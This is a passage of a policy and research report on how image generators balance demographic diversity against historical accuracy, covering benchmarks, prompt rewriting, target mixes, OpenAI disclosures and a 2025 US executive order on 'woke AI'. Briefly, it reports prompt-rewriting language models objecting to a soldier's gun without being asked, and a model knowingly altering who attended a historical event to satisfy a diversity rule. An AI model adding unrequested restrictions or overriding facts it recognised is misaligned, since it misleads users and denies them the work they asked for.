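Wan and colleagues propose finding out who was present before generating the image. In the version with retrieval, software searches Wikipedia for the people in the role. A language model uses the results to write an instruction describing the group's real make-up, which the software adds to the prompt alongside the diversity instruction. A simpler version skips the search and relies on what the language model learned in training.

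The table shows DALL·E 3's accuracy on the racial groups present, comparing both versions with telling a language model to "think step by step". Without any diversity instruction, accuracy was 64.9%.

| Step added after the diversity instruction | "Diverse racial groups" | "Irrespective of" race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| The language model's own knowledge | 66.1% | 60.9% |
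| Wikipedia search | 68.6% | 69.5% |

Retrieval recovered the lost accuracy and added about four more points. Excess diversity fell to between 14 and 15 points, below its starting level. For gender, both versions ended between 77.5% and 80.2%, close to the original 78.4%.

Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy for race but much less for gender, where accuracy reached only 70.0% and 71.8%. Wan and colleagues found that the language model could correctly identify that only men had taken part in an event and still plan to change this to satisfy the diversity instruction. Identifying the facts correctly doesn't prevent this error unless the system also gives them priority over the instruction.

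The retrieval result probably overstates how well the remedy would work in a product. The remedy used the same kind of search queries and the same source as the answer key, so it had access to much of the evidence behind the correct answers. A product would also receive requests about events that Wikipedia covers poorly. Even with access to that evidence, pictures still showed about 1.6 groups that weren't present at the event, which suggests that the image model didn't use some of the added facts or that FairFace misclassified the faces.

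### DivBench's two kinds of error

DoFaiR contains only historical events, so it can't test whether a generator that depicts history accurately also varies the people it shows as doctors. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivBench to test both. DivBench tests a version of Fair Diffusion, the steering method that picks a sex at random for each picture. Friedrich also led the work on that method.

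The benchmark has 60 short prompts. Twenty, such as "farmer" and "software developer", leave sex and ethnicity open. Another 20, such as "pope" and "actress", fix the person's sex, and the last 20, such as "viking" and "samurai", fix ethnicity. The researchers checked these labels against sources such as Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database of facts. For example, a Wikidata query for the kings of France returned only men.

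Each generator made 100 pictures per prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, labelled the people as male or female and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western. The scores are:

precision = correct groups shown ÷ all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown ÷ all groups that should appear

Over-diversification lowers precision, and under-diversification lowers recall. Here are two invented results for sex.

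| Prompt | Who should appear | Who appears | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | Men | Men and women | 1/2 = 50% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Chief executive | Men and women | Men | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |

The benchmark also reports an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 is 67% for both rows, so readers can't use it to distinguish female popes from an all-male set of chief executives.

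These formulas count which groups appear but don't account for how often. Friedrich and colleagues don't specify how many pictures a group must appear in to count. If one is enough, 99 pictures of male chief executives and one of a woman would give full recall. One female pope in 100 pictures, or one male pope that LLaVA mistook for a woman, would halve the precision.

### Which generators overcorrected

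Friedrich and colleagues tested nine generators. Nearly all had high precision, drawing popes as men and Vikings as white, for example, but most also had low recall because they drew too narrow a range of people for open prompts. One of the nine was Imagen 3, which Google introduced when it restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the highest recall and noticeably lower precision, which fits the errors Semafor found in 2024. It also had the highest F1 score, ahead of DALL·E 3, so a company that chose a generator by F1 alone would pick the one most likely to change the people a prompt specified.

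A model can achieve high precision without having learned history. A generator that draws nearly everyone as a Western man gets popes and Vikings right because of the same bias that makes it misrepresent chief executives. The hypothetical all-white generator that would beat DALL·E 3 on DoFaiR is a similar case.

### Rewriting that checks the context

The more useful comparison applied three interventions to the same model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Random steering pushed each picture toward a randomly chosen sex and ethnicity, whatever the prompt. The other two methods first prompted Llama 3, a language model, several times to complete a sentence about the gender and descent of someone in the role in the prompt, then kept the majority answer. That answer should include only men for "pope" and both sexes for "farmer".

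One of these methods used the answers to steer image generation, and the other wrote them into the prompt. Writing them into the prompt gave the highest precision, recall and F1. Steering with Llama 3's answers came second on precision and F1, and had much higher recall than the unmodified model. Random steering also increased diversity, but its precision was lower because it changed people whose sex or ethnicity the prompt had specified.

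Rewriting even had higher precision than Stable Diffusion 3.5 without any intervention, probably because it states what the original prompt only implied. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that generators do better with words such as "firewoman", which specify the person's sex, than with "pope", where the model has to infer it from the role. Adding "male" to a prompt for a pope helps the image model in the same way that Wikipedia helped DALL·E 3.

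The small size of DivBench makes minor differences unreliable. Each label is one-twentieth of its category, and making 100 pictures of every prompt doesn't compensate for having few prompts. Several labels are also disputable:

- "Sumo wrestler" counts as fully open, although professional sumo excludes women.
- "Witch" counts as female, although courts also convicted men of witchcraft.
- "Roman legionary" has a fixed ethnicity, although Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and the Middle East as well as Europe.
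- "Olympic medal winner" is among the prompts with a fixed ethnicity, although athletes from every group have won medals.

A generator that drew a North African legionary could lose precision even though the image was accurate. Llama 3 may also share the popular assumptions behind such labels, which would make the methods that rely on it look better than they are. These problems could change the ranking of generators with similar scores. They are less likely to explain why random steering lost precision while rewriting gained it, since both used the same image model and prompts.

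### Whether diversity and accuracy have to conflict

Huang and colleagues proved that the two goals do conflict when a single question is scored on both. Suppose a question has *k* possible groups as answers, and a model names the correct one a fraction *a* of the time. Evenness is 1 if the model names all groups equally often and 0 if it always names the same one. Its highest possible value is:

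maximum evenness = −[*a* × log *a* + (1 − *a*) × log((1 − *a*) ÷ (*k* − 1))] ÷ log *k*

With two groups, a model that is accurate half the time can split its outputs perfectly evenly between them. At 90% accuracy, evenness can't exceed 0.47, and at 100% it must be 0. A generator that always draws popes as men therefore has no diversity of sex in its popes, and no method can add any without making some of the images inaccurate.

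But a generator doesn't need to be both accurate and demographically balanced on the same prompt. It can draw every pope as a man and half its doctors as women without contradicting the proof. Huang and colleagues tested the two goals with separate questions. Some were factual questions about US statistics, such as which group has the highest unemployment rate. Others were everyday scenarios in which a model shouldn't assume anything from group statistics. GPT-4o scored 75% for facts and 97% for fairness.

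The image generators were much less accurate. Random guessing would score 37.5% on the factual questions, averaged over sex and race. DALL·E 3 scored 44%, and Midjourney, SDXL and FLUX 1.1 scored between 36% and 37%. The task was odd for image generators because it required a portrait of a person representing a statistic. Their fairness scores, which ranged from 61% to 91%, are also hard to interpret, because a model that drew a man for every question would get a perfect score for treating all questions alike. Still, the gap in factual accuracy is a good reason to have a language model decide who should appear in the image.

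EquiSteer provides the clearest evidence of how a context check changes the trade-off. This steering method has a gate that turns it off when the prompt states a group. Gaintseva and colleagues added the method's parts one at a time to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested eight occupations. The percentages below are approximate because they come from average distances from an even split.

| Version of the method | Average distance from an even split for open prompts | Men drawn for "male" prompts | Women drawn for "female" prompts |
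|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a randomly chosen sex | 16.5 points | 88% | 98% |
| Also removes existing signs of sex | 9.5 points | 73% | 89% |
| Also checks the prompt | 5.1 points | 99.5% | 99% |

Without the check, a stronger intervention made the results of open prompts more balanced but changed the sex of about 27% of the people the prompt described as male. With the check, nearly all of those errors disappeared. Balance on open prompts also improved, which is surprising because the check can only switch steering off. The test covers only explicit words such as "male" and "female", so it doesn't show how the check handles words such as "pope" that imply a person's sex.

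An instruction that ignores context can also fail to increase diversity. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* tested a fixed fairness instruction on two generators that use a language model to read the prompt. On a bias scale from 0 (an even mix) to 1, the average score for prompts that named only an occupation rose slightly, from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA 1.5. The researchers then had each generator's language model look for likely stereotypes in each prompt and write an instruction for it, keeping any attributes the user had stated. This lowered the scores to 0.804 for Qwen-Image and 0.746 for SANA 1.5.

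These improvements are modest, and both generators remained heavily skewed. Qwen-Image's pictures matched the prompts as well as before, while SANA 1.5's matched slightly less well. The bias score leaves out any attribute the prompt specifies, so it can't detect a man drawn for "a female data engineer". The evidence that the method follows such prompts is a set of example pictures.

Language models still make mistakes when they check the context. In one of the few errors in Peinl's test of historical prompts, Mistral made three of four kings of England female and specified a person of colour. ChatGPT wrote a prompt for a female pope that mentioned "blending cultural influences", and Stable Diffusion 3.5 ignored the sex and drew a Black pope, apparently because of that phrase.

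With long, specific prompts, the language models objected to a soldier's gun and to a copyrighted character, and Claude gave a Russian model black skin. Peinl suggests telling the rewriter to leave elaborate prompts alone. Users who have already written a paragraph of detail need a rewriter less.

The trade-off between diversity and accuracy is large for rules that ignore context and much smaller for rules that check it. DoFaiR's best results came from looking up the facts, and DivBench's came from a language model's judgement about each role. Both methods produced more accurate images for historical or fixed prompts than the generator did alone. The remaining loss of accuracy depends on how often the check is wrong, and neither benchmark has enough varied prompts to estimate that for a product with millions of users.

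### History without a diversity instruction

Removing diversity instructions doesn't make a generator historically accurate. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) tested three open models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, without adding diversity instructions. They generated 30,000 pictures from prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century", which combined 100 activities with ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st.

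The researchers used GPT-4o to estimate a plausible mix of people for each prompt, because no census covers groups such as people who listened to music in the 18th century. They then subtracted each group's estimated share from its share in the pictures, as measured with FairFace. For example, a group would be overrepresented by 30 percentage points if its estimated share was 40% but it made up 70% of the people pictured.

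FLUX.1 drew too many men for most activities, including cooking, for which GPT-4o predicted mostly women before the 20th century. But it drew too many women for education in the 17th and 18th centuries. White people were generally overrepresented, though scenes of religion and farming sometimes included more people of other ethnicities than expected. The images seem to have depended on what the models associated with the activity, and too little on the date.

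Image models also made similar mistakes with objects. An automatic check found anachronisms, such as headphones in the 18th century, in 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 19th century and 25% of its pictures of the 1930s. The check agreed with human judges 75% of the time.

GPT-4o's estimates are a weak standard for judging the mix of people in these pictures. Where historical data existed, for education, farming and work since the 19th century, the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points, but that data covered only sex and continent, not race. The prompts also don't name a country, and a plausible mix of people for "a person farming in the 17th century" depends on whether the farm is in France or China. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić present the estimates as a way to find large errors and warn against treating them as a standard every picture should meet.

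### Current models

Newer products also under-diversify age. In Balestri's audit of Nano Banana and GPT Image 1.5, the default person was usually between 20 and 35, and children and elderly people rarely appeared. None of the prompts specified the person's demographics, so the audit can't show whether these products change demographics that a prompt does specify.

Newer benchmarks also test knowledge of the past. For *TempViz* (2026), a test of image models' knowledge about time, two trained people compared generated pictures with reference images or lists of expected features. They judged visual errors separately from whether the picture showed what the prompt asked for.

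*Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a general test of image generators, has separate checklist items for social bias and historical accuracy, so a gain on one can't hide a loss on the other, as it can in DivBench's F1. But the historical item's examples are technology, clothing, architecture and lifestyle, and the bias item is about linking a gender to certain jobs or settings. A picture of the Founding Fathers with accurate coats and wigs could therefore pass both items even if it showed the wrong men.

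## Deciding which prompts to diversify, and toward what mix

A developer who wants a generator to vary the demographics of doctors but not popes needs one rule to identify prompts that leave a person's sex, ethnicity or age open, and another to set the target distribution for those prompts.

### An order of precedence

Five things can decide who appears in a picture. A workable rule checks them in this order and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

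1. What the user states, such as "white" or "female".
2. What the user's words imply. "Actress" implies a woman, and "grandfather" implies an older man.
3. What the historical or institutional setting fixes, such as the sex of a pope.
4. What the place suggests. A city or country makes some people likelier without ruling out the rest.
5. The target distribution, if nothing else has settled the matter.

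The system runs this check separately for each attribute, because most prompts specify some attributes and leave others open. For example, "an actress" specifies sex but not ethnicity.

The order matters only when two of these conflict. "A female pope" conflicts with history, but the system should draw a woman, because someone who types that phrase almost certainly knows that popes are men. "An actress at the Globe Theatre in 1600" should also produce a woman, though only men and boys acted on the London stage then. For "the colonial governor of Lagos in 1900", the place suggests a Black man, but the system should draw a white man, because Britain's colonial service appointed white men and the historical setting takes priority over the place.

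The table applies the rule to six prompts.

| Prompt | What settles it | Who should appear | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | Nothing | Adults of either sex and any ethnicity | Sex, ethnicity and age |
| A doctor in Lagos | The place | Mostly Black Nigerians | Sex and age |
| A white veterinarian | The user's description | White people | Sex and age |
| A medieval pope | The office and the period | Men, mostly Italian | Age, and ethnicity within a narrow range |
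| The Founding Fathers | History | White men | Neither sex nor ethnicity |
| The Founding Fathers, cast as in a modern musical | The user's casting instruction | Actors of several ethnicities | The exact mix |

Lagos has doctors from other countries, so occasionally showing an Indian doctor there wouldn't be a mistake. But a rule that picked from seven ethnic groups with equal probability would show a Black doctor in Lagos only one time in seven.

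The last two prompts name the same men, so a program that only searched for historical names would treat them alike. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, cite audiences' acclaim for *Hamilton*, a musical in which people of colour play the founders, as evidence that racially inaccurate pictures of historical figures aren't always a problem. The order of precedence can accommodate that, because *Hamilton*'s audience chose to see that cast, while a user who typed only "the Founding Fathers" didn't.

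Recognising which demographic traits a prompt's setting determines is the hardest step. It requires knowledge of the historical period, and language models often fail to notice when a difference between groups is relevant.

### Five candidate targets

When a prompt is open, the model's developer still has to choose a mix. The table shows the mix that each of five targets would produce in 100 pictures of "a software developer" requested by someone in the United States. The figures are rounded from US census and employment statistics.

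| Target | Women | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, with seven ethnic groups | 50 | 14 |
| The world's population | 50 | No reliable count |
| The population of the user's country | 50 | 75 |
| People who hold the job in that country | 20 | 56 |
| The user's own settings | Any number | Any number |

For sex, the first three targets are the same, so the choice is between showing women half the time and showing them a fifth of the time, which is their share of US software developers. For ethnicity, the targets and the ways of counting both differ widely. US statistics usually include Hispanic people who identify as white in the white total. Counting all Hispanic people separately would lower the white share from 75 to about 58 percent.

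Equal shares need no statistics, and they do the most to stop viewers from concluding that a software developer is a white man. But the result depends on which groups are on the list. With the four racial groups that Shen and colleagues used in their fine-tuning experiments, each group gets 25 pictures instead of 14. Equal shares also overrepresent small groups and mislead anyone who takes the images as information about the workforce.

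A mix based on the world's population favours no country, which suits a product with users everywhere. But no worldwide census sorts people into these ethnic groups, so the model's makers have to estimate the shares. About six in ten people live in Asia, so a user in Brazil or Kenya who asked for images of developers would mostly get people who look Asian. In the DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI conceded that its default might not match the make-up of "every, or even any" culture or region.

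Matching the mix to the population of the user's country would make pictures look familiar. A Nigerian user, for example, would see mostly Black software developers without having to ask. But the system would have to know where the user is, and the user's audience may be somewhere else. In a country where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, minorities would rarely see people like themselves.

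Matching the demographics of the people who hold a job is the easiest target to defend as accurate, and it suits a textbook chapter on the labour market. But it also reproduces past exclusion in new pictures. If few women write software partly because girls rarely see women doing it, a generator that shows 20 women in every 100 pictures of programmers helps keep the number low. The target can also be hard to set, because many countries don't publish figures by occupation and ethnicity, and the mix varies with the job title. Critical-care doctors, for example, have a different demographic mix from doctors in general.

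User settings let people choose a mix that suits their purpose, but most people never change a default, so the developer still has to pick one. Settings can also change more than the user expects. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023) describes a tool that lets users choose a target mix. In one case study, a user wanted pictures of children in science and picked the "parity" option. The tool balanced age as well as sex and ethnicity, and one of the children looked older than nine.

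#### The target hidden in a score

A developer who declines to name a target may still choose one through its measurements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, includes a statement that there is no single "correct" or ideal balance of characteristics. Yet OpenAI planned to measure its progress partly by Shannon entropy, which for sex is:

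entropy = −[*p* × log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the share of women. OpenAI's score rewards equal shares, rising from 0 when everyone is of one sex to 1 when the split is even. A generator that drew software developers with the same share of women as the profession has in the US would score 0.72, and could raise its score only by drawing more women, until they made up half.

OpenAI's results also show why a target has to apply to each prompt separately. For prompts about one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", the new generator drew women in 21% of pictures, up from 14% for DALL·E 3. If every prompt had produced 21% women, the average entropy would have been 0.74. It was 0.27, because most prompts produced a far more lopsided mix than the overall one. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same sex. A generator that drew only male engineers and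 only female nurses could reach 50% women overall without ever varying the sex within either occupation.

### What users say they want

Two small studies suggest that people like the idea of variety but don't reliably prefer it in practice, and that they resent it when it isn't explained.

Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 prompts to remove stereotypes. Scored with a rubric, the new pictures showed 51% to 69% less stereotyping, depending on the type of prompt. The researchers then interviewed 17 people in the United States, who each compared nine sets of original pictures with the new versions. Across the 153 comparisons, participants chose the new set 72 times, the original 66 times and neither 15 times, a difference too small to show a preference.

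This test also didn't isolate demographic variety, because the rewriting often changed the setting more than the person. A chief executive became a mixed group around a conference table, but "a musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert. Some participants may have been choosing between backgrounds.

The interviews are more informative. Before seeing any pictures, participants described what they expected, and they rarely mentioned sex or ethnicity. They often preferred pictures that felt familiar, even when these fitted the request less well. But expectations could change. One participant first said that pictures of light-skinned women with Western features matched "a beautiful person", but preferred the more varied set after seeing it.

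Shaw and colleagues compared four ways of handling a prompt. Their 29 participants, recruited at a university, each made a collage of ten pictures on a subject such as "a Syrian refugee" or "World War II". They started with a plain interface that drew what they typed, then tried to improve the collage with three others:

- A diversity interface rewrote the prompt using DALL·E 3's leaked rule about descent and gender.
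- A suggestion interface offered more detailed wordings for the user to choose from and edit.
- An "agonistic" interface, named after a theory of democracy that values open conflict, offered competing interpretations of the subject, each with a reason drawn from Wikipedia.

Participants felt less in control with the diversity interface than with the plain one. They replaced an average of 1.7 pictures when using it, compared with 2.9 when using suggestions and 3.1 when using competing interpretations. Many rejected its pictures as inaccurate. One said a picture of a racially mixed Chinese Communist Revolution looked as if modern people had been "slapped into the wrong time period".

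These participants weren't hostile to diversity. They gave it as a reason for 48% of the pictures they added with the agonistic interface, but only 28% of those they added with the diversity interface. One had pictured the signing of the Declaration of Independence as a group of white men and resisted the diversity interface's version, which showed people who weren't white but gave no historical reason for them. The agonistic interface then gave such a reason by offering Haiti's declaration, and the participant realised that many countries have one.

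The plain interface always came first, so the order may have affected comparisons with it. The task also encouraged reflection, since participants had to represent every relevant side of a subject, often a political one. Someone who needs a picture for a slide in two minutes may find five competing interpretations a nuisance.

Users also want variety in things other than demographics. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation (2025)* is a study of a tool that lets users decide what should differ between pictures. The topics participants chose themselves included the poses of a falling monkey and a logo for an AI start-up.

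### Hard cases

#### Mixed and disputed history

Some settings narrow the range without reducing it to one group. A Roman legionary could be Italian, North African or Syrian, but not Japanese. The system should vary people within the range the evidence supports, and it can do this even when historians disagree about the proportions.

Religious figures are harder cases. Jesus was a Jew from Galilee, and no description of his appearance survives from his lifetime. Artists in Europe, Ethiopia and elsewhere have long painted him to look like the people around them. A request for a historical reconstruction should therefore produce a different image from a request for an Ethiopian icon. If the user types only "Jesus", the system has to guess which tradition they have in mind.

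#### Fiction

A published character's source constrains the image, as a historical setting does. If a novel describes a detective as an elderly Belgian man, the system should draw him that way unless the user asks for something else. For a character the user has just invented, the system has only the user's description to follow, and it should sample any unspecified traits from the target distribution.

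Fantasy that borrows from history falls between these cases. The prompt "A Viking queen in a dragon-riding game" specifies the character's sex, but readers can reasonably disagree about whether the fantasy setting means her ethnicity need not match that of medieval Scandinavia.

#### Several people in one picture

A target for the overall mix across many pictures doesn't determine who appears in each one. Suppose the target is for 20% of the software developers in a generator's pictures to be women, and a prompt asks for a picture of four software developers. If the system picks each person's sex independently, about 41% of the pictures (0.8⁴) will show four men, even though the generator meets its target exactly. A critic could therefore find an all-male picture quickly.

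Replacing one man with a woman in each of those pictures would remove the problem but raise the overall share of women to 30%, so the developer has to decide whether the problem or the overall share matters more. OpenAI's generator drew women as 44% of the people in groups but only 21% of those pictured alone, so checking only the group pictures would have made it look nearly balanced.

Relationships between people also limit the mix. For "a family", the system should choose an ethnic background for the whole family before describing its members, but allow for mixed couples and adopted children.

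#### Prompts whose intent nobody can know

"A king at a banquet" might refer to medieval France, the Ashanti Empire or a fairy tale. The word "king" settles the sex, but the system can only estimate how likely it is that the user left ethnicity open. If that probability is *p*, varying the picture does less expected harm than leaving it alone when:

*p* > harm of a wrong override ÷ (harm of a wrong override + harm of a needlessly narrow picture)

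If a developer considers the two harms equal, the system should vary the king whenever *p* is above 50%. If overriding someone is five times as bad as failing to vary the king, *p* has to exceed 5/6, or about 83%. Nobody has measured this ratio, so the developer has to choose it. Writing it down at least lets other people object to it.

### Asking, offering variety and disclosing the rewrite

A system that can't tell what the user wants has three ways to involve them.

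The system can ask users what they want before drawing. This gives the most reliable answer, but it interrupts people, and interviews by Barve and colleagues suggest that many wouldn't have a sex or ethnicity in mind. Questions work best when the user probably knows the answer and the possible pictures are very different, such as when a prompt mentions the signing of a declaration of independence without saying whose.

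An image generator can return several different pictures and let the user pick. This suits a prompt like "a doctor", for which no choice is wrong. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a mode that can produce several images from one prompt and search the web before drawing. The search could also help it check a historical setting. Extra pictures take more computing power to generate, and they don't help when another program automatically takes the first result. And if one of four pictures of a medieval pope shows a woman, that picture is still wrong.

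Or it can disclose what it added, for example by noting that the user didn't specify ethnicity and the system chose one, next to an editable copy of the prompt. This requires almost no extra resources and takes no time from users who are satisfied. The first picture may still be wrong, but the user can see why and correct it. Shaw and colleagues didn't test a diversity interface that displayed its rewritten prompts. Their closest evidence is that 92% of participants ranked the suggestion interface above the diversity interface for control. The suggestion interface showed each proposed wording with a sample picture, and users could edit the wording before generating their own pictures.

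The system can tell the user every time it adds a demographic detail, because doing so takes little effort. It makes sense to show several pictures for open prompts and to ask questions only in the few cases where a wrong guess would waste the user's time.

### What developers have committed to

After the Gemini episode, Google still aimed to show a range of people for open prompts. But Raghavan wrote that a request for a specific type of person, or for people in a particular cultural or historical context, should "absolutely" get a response that accurately reflects it. He didn't say which to follow when the user's words contradict history. For "a female pope", an accurate response could mean a woman, to match the request, or a man, to match the historical record.

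OpenAI answered that question in 2025. If a user specifies attributes, it expects the model to follow the prompt "even if that means being historically inaccurate". Otherwise, it expects the model to show the Founding Fathers as they looked. This matches the order of precedence above. For open prompts, OpenAI wants a relevant range of people instead of only the most common demographics. It also points users to personalisation settings and says it eventually wants to adapt images to each user's location. In the earlier table's terms, it was moving from the world's population, its target for DALL·E 2, toward the user's country.

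The company also relaxed its refusals at that time. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a blog post by its head of model behaviour (writing as reservoirsamples), described a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

OpenAI publishes its current general rules for its models in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that most of these rules are defaults, meaning the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Context can shift a default about style, but only an explicit instruction can override one about truthfulness or objectivity. OpenAI doesn't apply this distinction to the people in pictures, but it would work well there. The range of doctors shown would be a style default, so context such as "in Lagos" could change it. Because the founders' ethnicity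 is a matter of fact, it would change only if the user asked for a modern musical.

OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, its hidden standing instructions, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. A hidden instruction that changed the founders' ethnicities would be hard to reconcile with that promise. However, the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, and OpenAI describes it as partly a target its models don't yet fully meet.

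OpenAI's recent system cards for image generation, the one for ChatGPT Images 2.0 from April 2026 and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, cover sexual content, violence, extremism and biological risks. Neither names a demographic target or reports how often men, women or any ethnic group appear. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI's newest generators do.

### Executive Order 14319

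President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Its first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name Gemini, but the description fits. It attributes the error to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy, with more confidence than the public evidence supports.

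Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that developers built according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual requests truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality means that a model doesn't manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

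The order applies to government purchases, not sales to the public. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

#### Whether it reaches image generators

The order's first example came from an image feature, but its binding rules cover only language models, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses". That definition excludes an image model on its own but includes the chat model that rewrites prompts in a product such as Gemini or ChatGPT. An agency that buys a chatbot with an image tool would therefore probably have to consider at least the chat model.

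A hidden rule that changed the founders' race or sex would plainly conflict with historical accuracy, while the case against a rule that varied the race or sex of doctors is less clear. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI, but it also lets vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A vendor that told users about its rule for doctors would therefore have a much better defence than one that hid it.

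#### The guidance of December 2025

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to turn the order into instructions for agencies. On 11 December, its director, Vought (2025), issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which told agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report violations. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

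Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, resources for users and a channel for complaints. An agency can also request system prompts, the results of bias tests, and details of any filters or instructions that a reseller has added. For tools that generate images or voices, agencies should use the guidance "where practicable" when they decide what documents to require, and they may choose to apply the contract terms too.

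Vought's guidance is worded more mildly than the order. It uses "woke" only when citing the order's title, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*. It also leaves out "such as DEI" when restating the neutrality principle.

#### What followed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, drafted a standard clause to carry out the policy. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general. GSA published it on 6 March with two weeks for comments. According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), GSA extended the deadline to 3 April at industry's request and left the clause out of its next contract update.

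A revised draft followed in June. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the unbiased-AI duty was the only area that became stricter. The March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a system complied with the two principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that contractors would have to pass duties on to their subcontractors.

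The new draft's title refers to large language models instead of AI systems, so the clause is less likely to cover an image generator sold on its own. It was still a proposal on 3 August, when contractors submitted the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

#### Arguments for and against

The administration argues that people increasingly learn from AI, so a model that distorts facts for a social aim does wide damage, and the government shouldn't pay for it. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that Vought presented the guidance as a way of "increasing trust" in AI. The policy's best feature for image generation is its emphasis on disclosure, because users who can read the added instructions can object to them, whatever their politics.

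Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the stated principles but doubts that the guidance can enforce them. Vendors test their own models, and users' complaints often go only to the vendor. Companies with existing contracts may escape review until renewal. Hickok's main example is xAI's Grok, which agencies kept using after civil society groups complained that it had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. If the government tolerates such output, the neutrality principle may constrain some kinds of bias more than others.

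Other critics worry that vendors will do too much to comply. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* (2026), civil society groups praised the first draft's provisions on human oversight but warned that the draft's breadth could suppress responsible practices that protect the public. A vendor unsure whether varying the doctors its model depicts counts as ideology could avoid the risk by removing the diversification step.

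The documents that every vendor must supply may not reveal whether this has happened. An agency that received the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 would not learn how the system determines whom to draw. The neutrality principle also covers only judgments that developers build in intentionally. A generator that draws nearly every doctor as a white man because of its training data would not violate the principle, but one that its developers designed to draw a wider range of people might.

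## Testing for overcorrection before release

The documents that AI vendors give federal buyers may not show whom an image generator depicts, but OpenAI has published the results of a test that covers both faults. They appear in the system card for GPT-4o's built-in image generator, released on 25 March 2025. No other developer has published as full an example.

### OpenAI's test of open prompts

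The open prompts asked for one person, such as "a doctor", or for a group, such as "three construction workers". OpenAI sampled each prompt 20 times, used software to label the people's sex, race and skin tone, and reported three measures for each attribute:

- **Class shares** are the percentages of people in each group, over all the prompts.
- **Frequency of heterogeneous outputs** is the share of prompts for which the 20 samples didn't all show the same group.
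- **Normalised Shannon entropy** scores evenness from 0 to 1, for any number of groups.

For *k* groups with shares *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, dividing by log *k* keeps the maximum at 1:

normalised entropy = −(*p*₁ × log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ × log *p*ₖ) ÷ log *k*

For example, if 14 of the 20 pictures show a white person and six show a Black person, the score with seven racial groups is 0.31. The table compares DALL·E 3 with the GPT-4o generator on prompts for one person.

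| Attribute | Largest group's share | Average entropy | Prompts with any variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men, 86% → 79% | 0.17 → 0.27 | 35% → 46% |
| Race | White, 90% → 67% | 0.13 → 0.36 | 52% → 85% |
| Skin tone | Light, 90% → 59% | 0.18 → 0.50 | 61% → 96% |

The new generator did better on every measure, but the last column overstates how varied the pictures were. A prompt counts as varied if just one of its 20 pictures differs from the rest. If a generator drew women 5% of the time for every prompt, about 64% of the prompts would count as varied. Labelling errors also inflate the figure. If software mislabelled 2% of faces, a third of the prompts that produced only one group would count as varied.

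Entropy can also rise while a group becomes rarer. The share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%, but the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%, and the share of Southeast Asian people stayed at 0%. Developers therefore need to check each group's share as well as the summary scores.

OpenAI planned to improve these results partly by adding more diverse examples to the model's later training. The fixed prompts need to be tested again after each new round of training, because the training can also change how the model responds to them.

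### Why DALL·E 3 looked mostly female in 2023 and mostly male in 2025

In its 2023 system card, OpenAI reported that the people DALL·E 3 drew by default were disproportionately white, young and female. In the 2025 test, 86% of DALL·E 3's images of a single person showed a man.

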